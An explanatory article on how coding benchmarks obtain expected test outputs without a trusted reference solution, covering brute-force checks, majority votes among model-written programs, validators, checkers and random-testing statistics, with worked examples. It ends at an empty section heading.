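# Establishing Expected Outputs for Coding Tests Without a Reference Solution: Brute-Force Checks, Majority Votes and LLM Adjudication

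## The problem of expected outputs when no trusted solution exists

A coding benchmark uses a collection of programming problems to measure how well language models write programs. Software runs each program on prepared inputs and compares its output with the expected output, which is what a correct program would print. The grades therefore depend on the expected outputs, and it isn't obvious where to get these for a newly written problem.

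Suppose the task is to print the largest sum of one or more neighboring numbers in a list of integers. A test input is the data a program receives, such as the list 2, −5, 3, 1. The expected output, or label, is what a correct program prints for that input, here 4 (from 3 + 1). A test suite is all of the problem's test inputs and their expected outputs. A program solves the problem only if it produces every expected output within a time limit.

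Anyone can work out the 4 by hand. But the problem might allow lists of up to 200,000 numbers, and the suite needs some lists that long to distinguish an efficient program from one that is correct but far too slow. The usual way to get expected outputs for those lists is to run a reference solution, a program people already trust to be correct, and save what it prints.

### Why evaluators write new problems

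Old contest problems usually have a reference solution. Contest websites keep their test suites private, but the problem statements and many contestants' programs are public. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides new test suites for 11,690 such problems. A language model wrote a program to generate test inputs for each problem, and a solution known to be correct supplied the outputs. Data cleaning removed every problem without a correct submission, for which there would have been no program to produce the outputs.

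A model may have seen old problems and their solutions in its training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination and bad tests as its two reasons for abandoning a benchmark used across the industry. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working code. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because that sample favors tasks with bad tests. Still, people had already validated these tasks, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI.

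Organizers of human contests have a similar worry that some teams will already know a problem. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for judges of the ICPC university contests, asks for original problems partly for this reason.

Writing original problems by hand takes a lot of work, so some evaluators generate them. For *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence had a language model turn 600 existing problems (seeds) into new ones, of which 492 remained after filtering. They posted the work in October 2025 and published it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In one example, the seed asks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list and the new problem asks for the longest non-decreasing one, so a memorized program that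 uses > instead of ≥ gives wrong answers. The tested models performed 31.2% worse on average on the new versions than on the seeds. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this drop to memorized solutions, but some of it must come from added difficulty, since many of the new versions merge two problems or raise the input size.

A problem made this way has no trusted solution. The model that wrote the problem can also write a program to solve it, but then the reference comes from the same kind of system that the benchmark is supposed to grade. The best of the 2025 models solved 21.6% of UniCode's hard problems at the first attempt, so a reference solution from any one of them would usually be wrong. A stronger model would solve more of them, but evaluators want problems that the strongest models still fail, and a model's own program is least reliable on those.

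Experts could write the solutions instead, but this is slow. Five experienced competitive programmers spent over 30 hours just reviewing 113 of the UniCode problems, at 10 to 20 minutes each, which is hardly enough time to write and debug a solution. Zheng and colleagues' automatic method costs about four cents per problem.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers have faced this problem for decades. A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behavior from incorrect behavior, and the test oracle problem is the problem of getting one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. It reports that researchers have made a lot of progress on generating test inputs automatically, but much less on determining what a program should do with them.

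Some failures, such as crashes, are easy to judge without knowing the right answer. A complete formal specification would settle the other cases, but most software doesn't have one. Testers can also use relations that must hold between outputs. In the example problem, reversing the list can't change the largest sum, so a program that prints different sums for a list and its reverse has a bug. Barr and colleagues classify such checks as metamorphic testing. These checks are easy to run, but they don't supply the right answer, and a program that prints the same wrong sum for both lists will pass.

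That leaves comparison with another program. Davis and Weyuker proposed a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in a different programming language. They had in mind programs written to find an answer nobody knows yet. A program that finds the largest sum in a list of 200,000 numbers fits that description.

Barr and colleagues reserve the phrase "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that is always right, which they say nobody can know except in trivial cases. Zheng and colleagues use the phrase for the outputs their pipeline produces. Under Barr and colleagues' definition, those outputs are estimates of ground truth, and some of them are wrong.

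### How a wrong expected output does damage

A test suite can reject a correct program, which Wang and colleagues call a false negative, or accept an incorrect one, which they call a false positive. Suite correctness is the share of correct programs that pass the whole suite, and suite coverage is the share of incorrect programs that the suite rejects.

One wrong label can cause both failures at once. For the list −3, −1, −2, the right answer is −1 because the problem requires at least one number. An easy mistake is to start the "best sum so far" at 0 and raise it whenever a larger sum turns up. A program with this mistake prints 0 for this list, but it prints the right answer for every list that contains a positive number. If the suite's label for this list is also 0, every correct program fails the test, while the faulty program passes the whole suite.

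A wrong label rejects correct programs more easily than it helps faulty ones. In a suite of fifty tests, one wrong label is enough to reject every correct program, even if the other forty-nine are right. A faulty program benefits only if it prints exactly the same wrong value, and the likelihood of that depends on where the label came from. If the label came from programs that started their best sum at 0, a model that makes the same mistake will match it every time.

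A suite can also accept wrong programs even if all its labels are correct. If it has no list of only negative numbers, it can't catch this mistake. Wang and colleagues treat this lack of coverage as a separate defect, and the remedy is more and better test inputs. Adding inputs doesn't correct existing wrong labels, and each new input needs a label that could also be wrong.

### What contest setters do

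People who write contest problems also start without a solution, and much of what the automatic pipelines do is modeled on their practice. Under the ICPC guidelines, a problem's author writes an intended solution and other judges write their own. To keep the solutions independent, the author is not supposed to give the other judges a summary of the method at first. The judges also write deliberately slow programs, mainly to set a time limit that those programs exceed. Verhoeff and colleagues note that these programs, which often work by exhaustive search, can also help confirm that the intended solutions behave correctly on at least some of the test data.

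A brute-force solver can check only some of the data because exhaustive search takes so long. For the example problem, it tries every starting point and every end point and keeps the largest sum. Three numbers produce six sums, but 200,000 numbers produce about 20 billion, which would take over three minutes at a hundred million operations per second. A good program goes through the list once and finishes in a fraction of a second. The slow program is simpler, though. It is close to the problem statement written out as code, so it has fewer places for a clever idea to go wrong, although its author can also make the mistake of starting the best sum at 0. Programmers run a fast program and a brute-force solver on many small inputs and look for differences, a method they call stress testing.

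The Polish Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students, goes further, according to *A Proposal for a Task Preparation Process* (Diks, Kubica and colleagues, 2008). One expert prepares the solutions and test data from scratch, even if the problem's author has handed in a finished solution. The verification stage adds another independent solution, which need not be fast, to check the output files. The organizers do this because an error in the test data found during the contest is, in their words, "really disastrous". Mareš and Skýpala, who built software to automate the routine parts, report in *Pisek* (2025) that major contests still follow these principles. In their system, one primary solution computes the expected outputs and other correct solutions check it.

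Even careful setters slip. Wang and colleagues mention that a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test case.

### Differential testing

The other precursor comes from testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In *Differential Testing for Software*, a report on work at the computer maker DIGITAL, McKeeman (1998) wrote, "The ugliest problem in testing is evaluating the result of a test." A compiler is so complicated that nobody can say in advance what every test should produce. McKeeman's approach was to generate random C programs, put each one through several C compilers, and compare the results. A difference suggested that at least one compiler had a bug. Software then cut the program that produced the difference from 500 or 600 lines to a few, and a person examined what was left.

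The method exposed new bugs in C compilers every day while DIGITAL used it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) later reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs from three years of this kind of random testing. Every compiler tested, including widely used ones, silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

Two C compilers can produce different results for the same program without either having a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices open. Correct solutions to a programming problem can likewise produce different outputs when the problem allows several correct answers.

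McKeeman also suggested using votes to compare the quality of competing compilers, by running a million tests and assuming that the majority is right. The developers of an outvoted compiler could then "either fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong." The majority was therefore only presumed right, and the outvoted developers had a motive to challenge it. N-version programming, which Barr and colleagues describe, is more similar to the vote in UniCode. Engineers use it in systems that must keep running despite faults. They run several versions of a program side by side, and when the results differ, a vote decides which output the system uses.

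Compiler testing and pipelines that build expected outputs use agreement between programs differently. McKeeman's system discarded a test when all the compilers agreed, because there was nothing to investigate. If they all had the same bug, the result was one missed bug. A pipeline that builds expected outputs keeps the cases on which programs agree and takes the agreed output as correct. If the programs all made the same mistake, the wrong answer becomes the expected output, and correct programs fail the test.

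### The procedure in UniCode

Zheng and colleagues combine the two practices. Their procedure for finding the expected outputs goes as follows (they count the last two steps as one stage):

1. **Brute-force check.** Language models write a brute-force solver and a number of fast programs, the candidate solvers. The brute-force solver supplies the expected outputs for small inputs. A candidate solver enters the trusted pool only if it matches the brute-force solver on every small input.
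2. **Strict majority vote.** For each large input, every program in the trusted pool runs. If more than half of them print the same output, that becomes the expected output.
3. **Adjudication.** If no output has more than half of the votes, the two most common outputs go to a language model, the adjudicator, which analyzes them and tries to decide between them.
4. **Discard.** If the adjudicator reaches no clear decision, the test input is dropped from the suite.

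Zheng and colleagues say that this mirrors a rigorous human validation process, and the order of work is similar. In a contest, though, different people write the independent solutions, and when their results disagree, they go back to the problem until they understand it. Here language models write all the programs, quite possibly with the same tendencies, and a disagreement ends with a model's judgment or a deleted test.

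Suppose one candidate solver for the example problem starts its best sum at 0. On the small input −3, −1, −2, it prints 0, while a correct brute-force solver prints −1, so the candidate is excluded from the vote on the long lists. The small inputs catch this fault only if they include an all-negative list. Otherwise, the faulty candidate stays in the trusted pool and votes for 0 on a list of 200,000 negative numbers. If more than half of the pool has the same fault, 0 becomes the label and the case never reaches the adjudicator.

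## Preparing valid inputs and deciding when two outputs agree

UniCode's procedure runs several programs on the same test input and compares their outputs. The comparison is useful only if the input has a correct answer and the software can recognize when two outputs that look different are both correct.

Wang and colleagues tested the original CodeContests, the dataset whose tests CodeContests+ replaces, by running up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect contest submissions on each of 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the test suite rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. They attribute this mainly to two flaws: many test inputs broke the problem's own rules, and the dataset had no way to accept a correct answer that differed from the stored one.

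### Why an invalid input has no right answer

A problem statement defines which inputs are valid. Suppose the largest-sum problem allows between 1 and 200,000 numbers, each between −1,000 and 1,000. A correct program can rely on these limits and may do anything on an input that violates them.

If a test contains an empty list, one correct program crashes when it looks up the first number, while another, which starts its best sum at a huge negative number, prints that number. Large values can also cause disagreement. Under the promised limits, no sum can exceed 200 million, so a programmer can safely use a 32-bit integer, which holds values up to about 2.1 billion. If a test instead contains 200,000 numbers that are each a billion, the 32-bit program overflows and prints a wrong sum, while a program with 64-bit integers prints 200 trillion.

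In a pipeline that relies on agreement, these differences look like bugs. If a correct candidate solver crashes on a small invalid input, it doesn't match the brute-force solver, so the candidate never enters the trusted pool. On a large invalid input, the vote may split. If most programs happen to treat the broken input the same way, the vote succeeds and a meaningless value becomes the label.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) compared verdicts from four existing datasets with official contest verdicts. The datasets rejected 26% to 46% of correct programs but accepted only 8% to 12% of incorrect ones, and the paper often traced the wrongful rejections to invalid inputs.

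Some promises concern an input's structure rather than its size. One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks for an order of tasks in which each task comes after the ones it depends on. No such order exists if A depends on B and B depends on A, so the promise is that the dependencies contain no cycle. CodeContests got its extra tests by mutating existing inputs, and changing one dependency can create a cycle. Wang and colleagues ran validators written by a language model on CodeContests' 1.18 million generated tests, and only 67.1% passed. Mistakes in the validators also affect that figure.

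### Generators

A language model can write out a short list of numbers, but not one with 200,000. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o directly for test inputs for *rStar-Coder*, a dataset of training problems from Microsoft Research Asia. Most of the inputs had sizes between 1 and 100, and none exceeded 1,000. Pipelines therefore have the model write a generator, a program that produces test inputs.

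Zheng and colleagues use three types of input in UniCode. Random inputs are drawn broadly from everything the constraints allow. Adversarial inputs are designed to expose slow programs and boundary mistakes, for example with maximum-length lists, values that are all as large as possible, or values that alternate between large and small. Corner inputs are small but awkward. For the largest-sum problem, a corner input could be a single number or the all-negative list from the previous section. A random generator would almost never produce an all-negative list longer than a few numbers. Each suite has 20 random, 20 adversarial and 10 corner inputs, a mix the team chose by experiment.

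Liu and colleagues control input size directly. For each problem, GPT-4o writes a generator that takes one or more scale parameters, such as the length of a list or the number of rows and columns in a grid. The pipeline calls the generator with the values 1 to 9 and with the powers of ten up to 100,000. If a value breaks the problem's limits, the generator returns nothing. The smallest inputs suit a brute-force solver, and the largest expose slow programs. However, a fixed set of sizes can miss a problem's maximum. In the largest-sum problem, it would stop at 100,000 numbers, half the permitted length.

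Picking values at random often fails when the constraints tie the values together. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that built HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems whose expected outputs come from human-written solutions. One example in the pipeline's prompts is a problem about sticks that can't form a polygon. Sticks can't form a polygon exactly when the longest is at least as long as all the others together, which is almost never true of a large random set. A generator that draws sets until one fits might run practically forever, so the prompt forbids such loops. The model must instead choose the longest stick first, then a total length for the others that doesn't exceed it, and split that total at random.

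Even valid random inputs can be nearly useless. If a problem asks for "Yes" or "No" and "Yes" requires a special arrangement, almost every random input produces "No", so a program that always prints "No" can pass. To avoid this, He and colleagues have the model write a separate input generator for each kind of answer. The same problem affects voting, because programs agreeing on "No" for fifty such inputs is weak evidence that they are correct.

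An auditor must be able to recreate the inputs. Wang and colleagues compute a generator's random seed from the command that runs it, so the same command produces the same test input, even on a different computer.

### Validators

Generators make mistakes, so before any solver runs on an input, a validator checks its format, its ranges and the structural properties the problem guarantees. In their prompt, He and colleagues point out that a validator must check any statement beginning "It's guaranteed that". In Wang and colleagues' system, the validator also reports which constraint an input broke, and the model uses the report to repair the generator.

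A validator can be too strict or too lenient. Wang and colleagues check for excessive strictness by running each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which it should accept. This check can't reveal a constraint that the model overlooked, because even a validator that accepts everything would pass on valid samples. They say they have no automatic remedy for this, and that a small number of invalid inputs get through as a result.

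Zhou and colleagues attack this weakness with invalid examples:

1. A language model writes 40 small test inputs for the problem. Ten are valid and 30 are nearly valid, meaning that a minor change would make them legal.
2. The model writes three candidate validators.
3. Each validator classifies all 40 inputs, and its score is the number it gets right.
4. The pipeline keeps the validator with the highest score.

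One of their example problems is to find two perpendicular line segments, each at least K long, inside a grid of width X and height Y. The problem statement guarantees that a solution exists. With X = 4, Y = 4 and K = 5, the two diagonals work because each is about 5.66 long. With K = 6, no segment fits, so the input is invalid. Both inputs respect the stated ranges, so a validator that only checks ranges accepts both and loses a point.

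The 30-to-10 split favors strict validators, because a validator that rejects everything would score 30 while one that accepts everything would score only 10. This bias is reasonable, since rejecting a valid input usually loses only one test, while accepting an invalid one can produce a bad label. But if the validator rejects a whole class of valid inputs, such as lists with one number, the suite will have no test of that case.

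The measured benefit of this selection is small. On 720 recent contest problems, Zhou and colleagues' full system wrongly rejected 1.2% of correct programs. Without the selection of validators or of checkers, the figure rose to 1.3% or 1.4%, which is within the 0.3-point margin of error. They used GPT-5 for this experiment and suggest that the step helps weaker models more. The selection can also miss errors, because the same model writes the 40 inputs and the validators and may misread a constraint in both. This risk is greater with UniCode's prompts for random and adversarial inputs, which ask for the generator and its validator in a single reply.

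He and colleagues let the model skip checks that would take too long, because a generator can often satisfy those constraints by construction. In one example, the input has to come from some ordering of the numbers 1 to n. Checking this would mean solving the problem. The generator can instead start from an ordering and compute the input from it, but nothing then checks that the input meets the constraint.

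### Spaces, decimals and order

Even on a valid input, correct programs don't always print identical text. The simplest differences are in whitespace. He and colleagues' default comparison removes spaces at the end of each line and blank lines at the end of the output, then requires the rest to match exactly. A program that prints two spaces between numbers instead of one would still fail. Wang and colleagues also offer a comparison that splits the output into words and numbers, ignoring the whitespace between them. This accepts the double space, but it also treats a grid printed on one line as equal to the same grid printed on several. Other built-in comparisons accept "YES" for "Yes".

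Comparing decimal outputs requires a tolerance, because two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the last digits. Wang and colleagues' ready-made comparisons allow an error of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, either absolute or relative to the size of the answer. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, an answer of one billion may be off by 1,000.

Tolerances cause a problem in voting that they don't cause in grading. Suppose three programs print 1.0000000, 1.0000008 and 1.0000016, and the tolerance is one millionth. The middle output agrees with the other two, but those two don't agree with each other, so it's unclear whether this is one group of three votes or something smaller. A pipeline needs a rule for such cases, such as counting how many outputs lie within the tolerance of each one and taking the output with the highest count.

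If a problem asks for a list in any order, sorting both lists before comparing them is enough. The common shortcut of converting them to sets also removes duplicates, so 2, 2, 3 would match 2, 3.

### Many correct answers

Reformatting doesn't help when the correct answers are different in substance. Suppose a problem asks for any shortest path from town 1 to town 5. Roads connect town 1 to towns 2, 3 and 4, and connect each of those to town 5. There are three shortest paths, each with two roads. Seven solvers print the following:

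| Output | Solvers | Do all the roads exist? | Roads used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 5 | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| 1 3 5 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 1 4 5 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 1 5 | 1 | No | – |

Six of the seven solvers are right, but a strict majority needs four identical outputs and no output appears more than three times. Under UniCode's rules, the adjudicator would then have to choose between 1 2 5 and 1 3 5, which are both correct. If it chooses 1 2 5, that becomes the label, and three of the six correct solvers would fail the test. If it reaches no decision, the suite loses a good test input.

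A successful vote can be worse than a failed one. Many programs look at roads in numerical order, so four or five of the seven might well print 1 2 5. The case then looks settled, so nobody examines it, and every correct program that breaks ties differently fails. Liu and colleagues' voting rule is especially sensitive to this because it requires a majority of solvers to print identical outputs on every one of at least 50 inputs, so a single different tie-break removes a correct solver from the group.

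Zheng and colleagues avoid the issue by telling the model to write problems with one correct answer, not tasks such as "output one possible combination". This makes the vote much simpler, but it excludes many problems. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest website, have several valid answers. The approach also depends on the model identifying when a problem has more than one.

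### Checkers

The alternative is a checker, a program that reads the test input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. For the path problem, it confirms that the path starts at town 1, ends at town 5 and uses only existing roads, so it rejects the output "1 5". The checker also needs the required path length, which normally comes from a reference solution's output. Without a reference solution, the solvers can vote on the length instead of the path. Six of them agree on a length of two roads, and the suite can store that number as the expected output.

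Some checkers need no expected output. One HardTests problem gives two limits and asks for two different whole numbers between them, where the larger is divisible by the smaller. For the limits 1 and 10, both "1 2" and "3 9" are right, and a checker can confirm either with a few lines of arithmetic.

He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the HardTests problems needed a special judging function, their name for a checker that does more than compare text. GPT-4o classified the problems, so this figure is a model's estimate, but it is close to Wang and colleagues' figure for Codeforces. Some of these problems don't contain a phrase like "print any of them", and He and colleagues warn the model about this in their prompt.

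Zhou and colleagues choose checkers much as they choose validators. The model writes 40 cases, each with a valid input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the reference solution's output and the verdict a good checker should reach. The pipeline keeps whichever of three checkers gets the most verdicts right. For a new problem, a model also writes the reference solution, so some of the reference outputs may be wrong.

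According to Wang and colleagues, checkers written by a model go wrong mainly on problems with many correct answers, and more often by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones. As a safeguard, they give the checker the sample output from the problem statement as both the program's output and the reference. This catches a checker that crashes or misreads the format, but not one that only compares text, because the sample output always matches itself.

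The opposite mistake is to leave out a condition. A checker for the path problem might confirm that the roads exist but not check the path's length, and so accept a detour. If the pipeline uses this checker in the brute-force check, faulty candidates enter the trusted pool. If it also uses the checker for grading, as He and colleagues do, detours pass grading too.

A checker normally relies on one of its two outputs being correct, which a pipeline without a reference solution cannot guarantee. The checker for the divisibility problem ignores the reference output, so if a brute-force solver printed garbage and that was used as the reference, the checker would still report agreement with a correct candidate solver. Swapping the two outputs exposes the garbage. When neither program is trusted, it is safer to run the checker with the outputs in both orders and count them as equivalent only if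 it accepts both times.

### Problems without an expected output

In an interactive problem, such as guessing a hidden number, the program sends queries and receives answers while it runs. Two correct programs may send different queries, so comparing their full outputs is not useful, although their final answers can still agree. Wang and colleagues removed such problems from their dataset. Zhou and colleagues have the model write a program that acts as the judge, and they keep the version that accepts the reference solution and rejects the largest number of deliberately broken copies of it. This selection again requires a reference solution.

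Expected outputs are even harder to establish for open-ended optimization problems. *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) creates such problems by altering ordinary contest problems, initially taken from HardTests. A model can change the goal, restrict the permitted outputs or allow more general inputs. In one standard problem, for example, the task is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, and a simple method does this quickly. If each point may have only a few links, no efficient method is known that always finds the cheapest set, and on a large network nobody can confirm that a given answer is the best.

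FrontierSmith therefore scores each answer between 0 and 1 against a baseline, which can be a quite simple solution. When lower cost is better, the formula is

score = max(0, (baseline cost − program's cost) / max(baseline cost, program's cost)).

If the baseline costs 100, a network that costs 80 scores 0.2 and one that costs 70 scores 0.3. Both are valid answers, and a third program might find one that costs 65. If most programs print a network that costs 80, this shows that they use a similar method, not that 80 is the minimum, so a majority vote can't establish an expected output here.

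FrontierSmith has a solver model write ten solutions to each candidate problem and another model judge which pairs use different strategies, then keeps the problems with the most variety. In a comparison of ten problems from each source, about 40% of the pairs used different strategies on open-ended problems, compared with 14% on hard HardTests problems. A pipeline that builds labels from agreement would tend to throw out the problems FrontierSmith selects.

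One model-based agent writes the test inputs and another writes the scoring program, and both are then checked by running sampled solutions. If a solution crashes on an input, the first agent revises the input. If all the solutions get nearly the same score, or the scores contradict the solutions' relative quality, the second agent revises the scoring program. Only 10% of the candidates that reached this stage ended up with inputs and a scoring program that passed. The crash rule is debatable because a solution can also crash from its own bug.

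Agreement is still useful for these problems when the inputs are small. On a network of six points, a brute-force solver can try every set of links to find the minimum, and a program meant to be exact should reach the same value.

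## Checking candidate programs against a brute-force solver on small inputs

Once a pipeline has valid inputs and a rule for comparing outputs, it can begin selecting which programs to include in the vote. UniCode and AutoCode both use a brute-force solver for this, but they differ in how many fast programs they check and in what happens when one fails.

### Building the trusted pool

Zheng and colleagues first have a language model write several brute-force solvers and rely on consensus among them to get a reliable one. A simple way to do this is to run five solvers on the same small inputs and group those that print identical outputs on every input. If four match everywhere and the fifth prints 0 for an all-negative list, any of the four can be used. If they split two, two and one, there is no consensus, and the shortest input on which they differ often shows which sentence of the problem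 statement they implement differently.

The chosen solver, B, then runs on the set of small inputs, Iₛ, and so do the candidate solvers, C₁, C₂ and so on. As a formula, the trusted pool is

P = { Cᵢ : Cᵢ(x) = B(x) for every x in Iₛ }.

The check rejects a candidate that disagrees with B on even one of 1,000 inputs, or that crashes on one. If each input has one correct answer, this rule never rejects a correct candidate as long as B is right on every input. If B is wrong on even one, the rule rejects every correct candidate.

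Zhou and colleagues use a simpler check in AutoCode. A model starts from a random Codeforces problem of easy to medium-hard difficulty and writes a new problem with one fast solution and one brute-force solution. Both solutions run on the complete test data, which covers small cases thoroughly, and the checker compares their outputs. The brute-force solution may time out on large tests, but any other inconsistency disqualifies the problem.

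This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. Out of 100 problems, 86 start with a correct fast solution. The check keeps 73 problems, about 69 of which have a correct one. It therefore discards about 10 of the 14 problems with incorrect fast solutions, along with about 17 of those with correct ones. In some of those 17 cases, the brute-force solution was presumably wrong. In others, the fast solution may have had a real bug, because the human experts' rubric allows minor implementation errors if the core idea is right. Losing these problems matters little when a model can write replacements.

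When a fast program is faulty, UniCode discards only that candidate, and the rest of the pool can still vote on the large inputs. AutoCode discards the whole problem, and when it keeps a problem, the labels for the large inputs come from a single program. AutoCode's design also favors problems that the model can already solve. Zhou and colleagues found that about 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them, and they acknowledge that their check filters such problems out. These problems may be the most valuable ones for a benchmark.

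### Why exhaustive search makes different mistakes

A fast algorithm saves time by skipping most of the possibilities, which is valid only if some claim about the problem is true. If the claim is false, a program can implement the algorithm correctly and still give wrong answers.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the new problem asks for exactly k numbers to be removed from a list so that the rest can form a palindrome (a sequence that reads the same in both directions) in which odd and even numbers alternate. Programs by GPT-4o and Gemini checked only whether removing k numbers could leave suitable counts of odd and even numbers. The list 1, 2, 3, 5 with k = 1 passes this check, because removing the 5 leaves two odd numbers and one even number. But all four numbers are different, so no three of them can form a palindrome.

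A brute-force solver doesn't need the claim about counts. It removes each number in turn, puts the remaining three in every order, and checks whether any of the 24 arrangements is an alternating palindrome. None is, so it reports that the task is impossible.

Models often return to the logic of the seed problem in this way, which Zheng and colleagues call seed-problem regression. They expect exhaustive search to avoid such errors, and Zhou and colleagues describe a brute-force solution as very unlikely to be incorrect. The argument is good for false shortcuts but weaker for misreadings, because the model still has to write the condition that the brute-force solver tests, and it can write the same wrong condition into both programs.

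### How small the inputs have to be

Zheng and colleagues assume a computer that performs 100 million operations per second and allow a brute-force solver 50 seconds, ten times the limit for a fast program. The solver can therefore perform five billion operations. The largest input it can handle depends on how quickly the work grows with the input's length, n. The last column below shows the largest input size if 1,000 inputs share the 50 seconds, with five million operations each.

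| Operations needed | Example | Largest n, one input | Largest n, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | Compare every pair | about 70,000 | about 2,200 |
| n³ | Compare every triple | about 1,700 | 170 |
| 2ⁿ | Go through every selection | 32 | 22 |
| n × 2ⁿ | Go through every selection and read all of it | 27 | 18 |
| n! | Go through every ordering | 12 | 10 |

"Small" can thus mean a dozen numbers or tens of thousands. Zheng and colleagues give a favorable example, counting the pairs in a list that are in the wrong order. A fast program handles 20 million numbers in five seconds. Comparing every pair would take about 46 days for that list, but only a second or two for 10,000 numbers, which is already a realistic test.

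More computing power barely raises the limits at the other end of the table. Doubling the time raises the limit for a 2ⁿ search by one, and going from 12 to 13 numbers in an n! search takes 13 times as long. If a solver in Python runs at a tenth of the assumed speed, the limit for a 2ⁿ search falls by three or four.

### The subsequence example in full

UniCode's change from the longest increasing subsequence to the longest non-decreasing one shows how much the choice of small inputs matters. A subsequence is what remains after deleting some numbers from a list without reordering the rest. The answer to each problem is the length of the longest subsequence that meets its rule. In the seed problem, each number must be larger than the one before it, so values can't repeat, while the new problem allows repeats.

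For the list 1, 3, 3, 2, the brute-force solver tries all 16 ways of keeping or deleting the four numbers. The longest selection that never decreases is 1, 3, 3, so it prints the length, 3. Under the seed's rule, the answer would be 2.

The usual fast program reads the list once. For each length, it stores the smallest number that can end a subsequence of that length. When it reads a number x, the strict version replaces the first stored number that is at least x with x, while the non-decreasing version replaces the first one that is greater than x. If there is no such number, either version adds x at the end. The answer is how many numbers are stored once the whole list has been read.

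| Number read | Stored by the strict version | Stored by the non-decreasing version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Answer | 2 | 3 |

The two programs differ in a single comparison. The stored numbers 1, 2, 3 aren't a subsequence of the list, so it takes some thought to see why counting them gives the right answer, whereas you can see that the brute-force solver is correct without such reasoning.

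Suppose a model writes ten candidate solvers and seven of them keep the strict comparison from the seed. The problem allows values up to a billion, so a generator that samples broadly might draw eight numbers between 1 and a billion for each small input. Eight numbers form 28 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of being equal, so 1,000 such lists have only about one chance in 36,000 of containing any tie. Without ties the two versions always agree, so all ten candidates enter the pool.

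If the generator draws the eight numbers from 1 to 3 instead, almost every list exposes the fault. The strict answer can't exceed 3 because there are only three values. With eight numbers, some value must appear at least three times, so the correct answer is at least 3. The two versions agree only if both answers are exactly 3, which happens for fewer than 2% of the possible lists. The chance that two random lists both miss the fault is less than 1 in 2,500. Testing on these lists eliminates the seven strict candidates and leaves three correct ones.

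Filtering the pool changes the result of the vote. On a large input of 100,000 random numbers from 1 to 100, the strict answer is practically certain to be 100, its maximum. The correct answer is at least 1,000, since some value must appear that often. If all ten candidates are still in the pool, seven print 100, and the majority vote gives the suite a label that is wrong by a factor of at least ten. In the filtered pool, the three remaining candidates agree on the correct answer.

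For this problem, a program of intermediate speed could also avoid the need to rely on the vote. For each position, it looks back at all earlier positions to compute the longest subsequence that ends there. On 100,000 numbers it examines about five billion pairs, which just fits into 50 seconds at one operation per pair. Its logic is almost as simple as that of the exhaustive search, but it includes the comparison that seven candidates got wrong. If such a program exists and matches the exhaustive search on lists with ties, it can check the labels for large inputs directly.

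### What agreement on random inputs establishes

Suppose a candidate matches the brute-force solver on N random inputs. Statistics can put a limit on how often the two would disagree if the test continued. If they disagree on a share p of all the inputs the generator could produce, the chance of seeing no disagreement in N independent inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

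p = 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 inputs without a difference, the disagreement rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. After 50 it is only below about 6%.

The 95% applies to one candidate. A candidate with a disagreement rate above 3/N passes all N tests less than 5% of the time, but if ten such candidates are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. To keep that chance below 5% for all ten, the bound has to be about 5.3/N.

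A more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution the inputs came from. In the subsequence example, testing 1,000 lists with values up to a billion would correctly show that the strict program disagrees on fewer than 0.3% of such lists, and the real rate is far lower. But on lists with values from 1 to 3, the same program disagrees more than 98% of the time. The bound also covers only disagreement with the brute-force solver, not errors that both programs make.

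More inputs from the same generator may add very little. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) derives a number of random tests that should be enough, and compares test sets of that size with sets twice as large. The larger sets reached no more of the code and exposed almost no additional faults. One explanation in the paper is that some code runs only for a tiny fraction of the inputs. If so, changing the generator is better than running it longer.

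A pipeline can often test every small input instead of sampling at random. There are 9,840 lists of one to eight numbers with values from 1 to 3, and an exhaustive search can process all of them in about a fifth of a second at the assumed speed. A random draw of these lists would rarely include the shortest ones, because two-thirds of the lists have eight numbers and only three lists have a single number. Zhou and colleagues generate all small combinations to get this kind of coverage.

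For some problems, complete enumeration gives an even stronger result. The subsequence programs only compare numbers with each other, so they treat 10, 70, 70 exactly like 1, 2, 2. The 46,656 lists of six numbers from 1 to 6 cover every way six numbers can be ordered, including ties. If a candidate that works only by comparison matches a correct brute-force solver on all of these lists, it is right for every list of six numbers, but it could still fail on a list of seven.

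### The small-scope hypothesis

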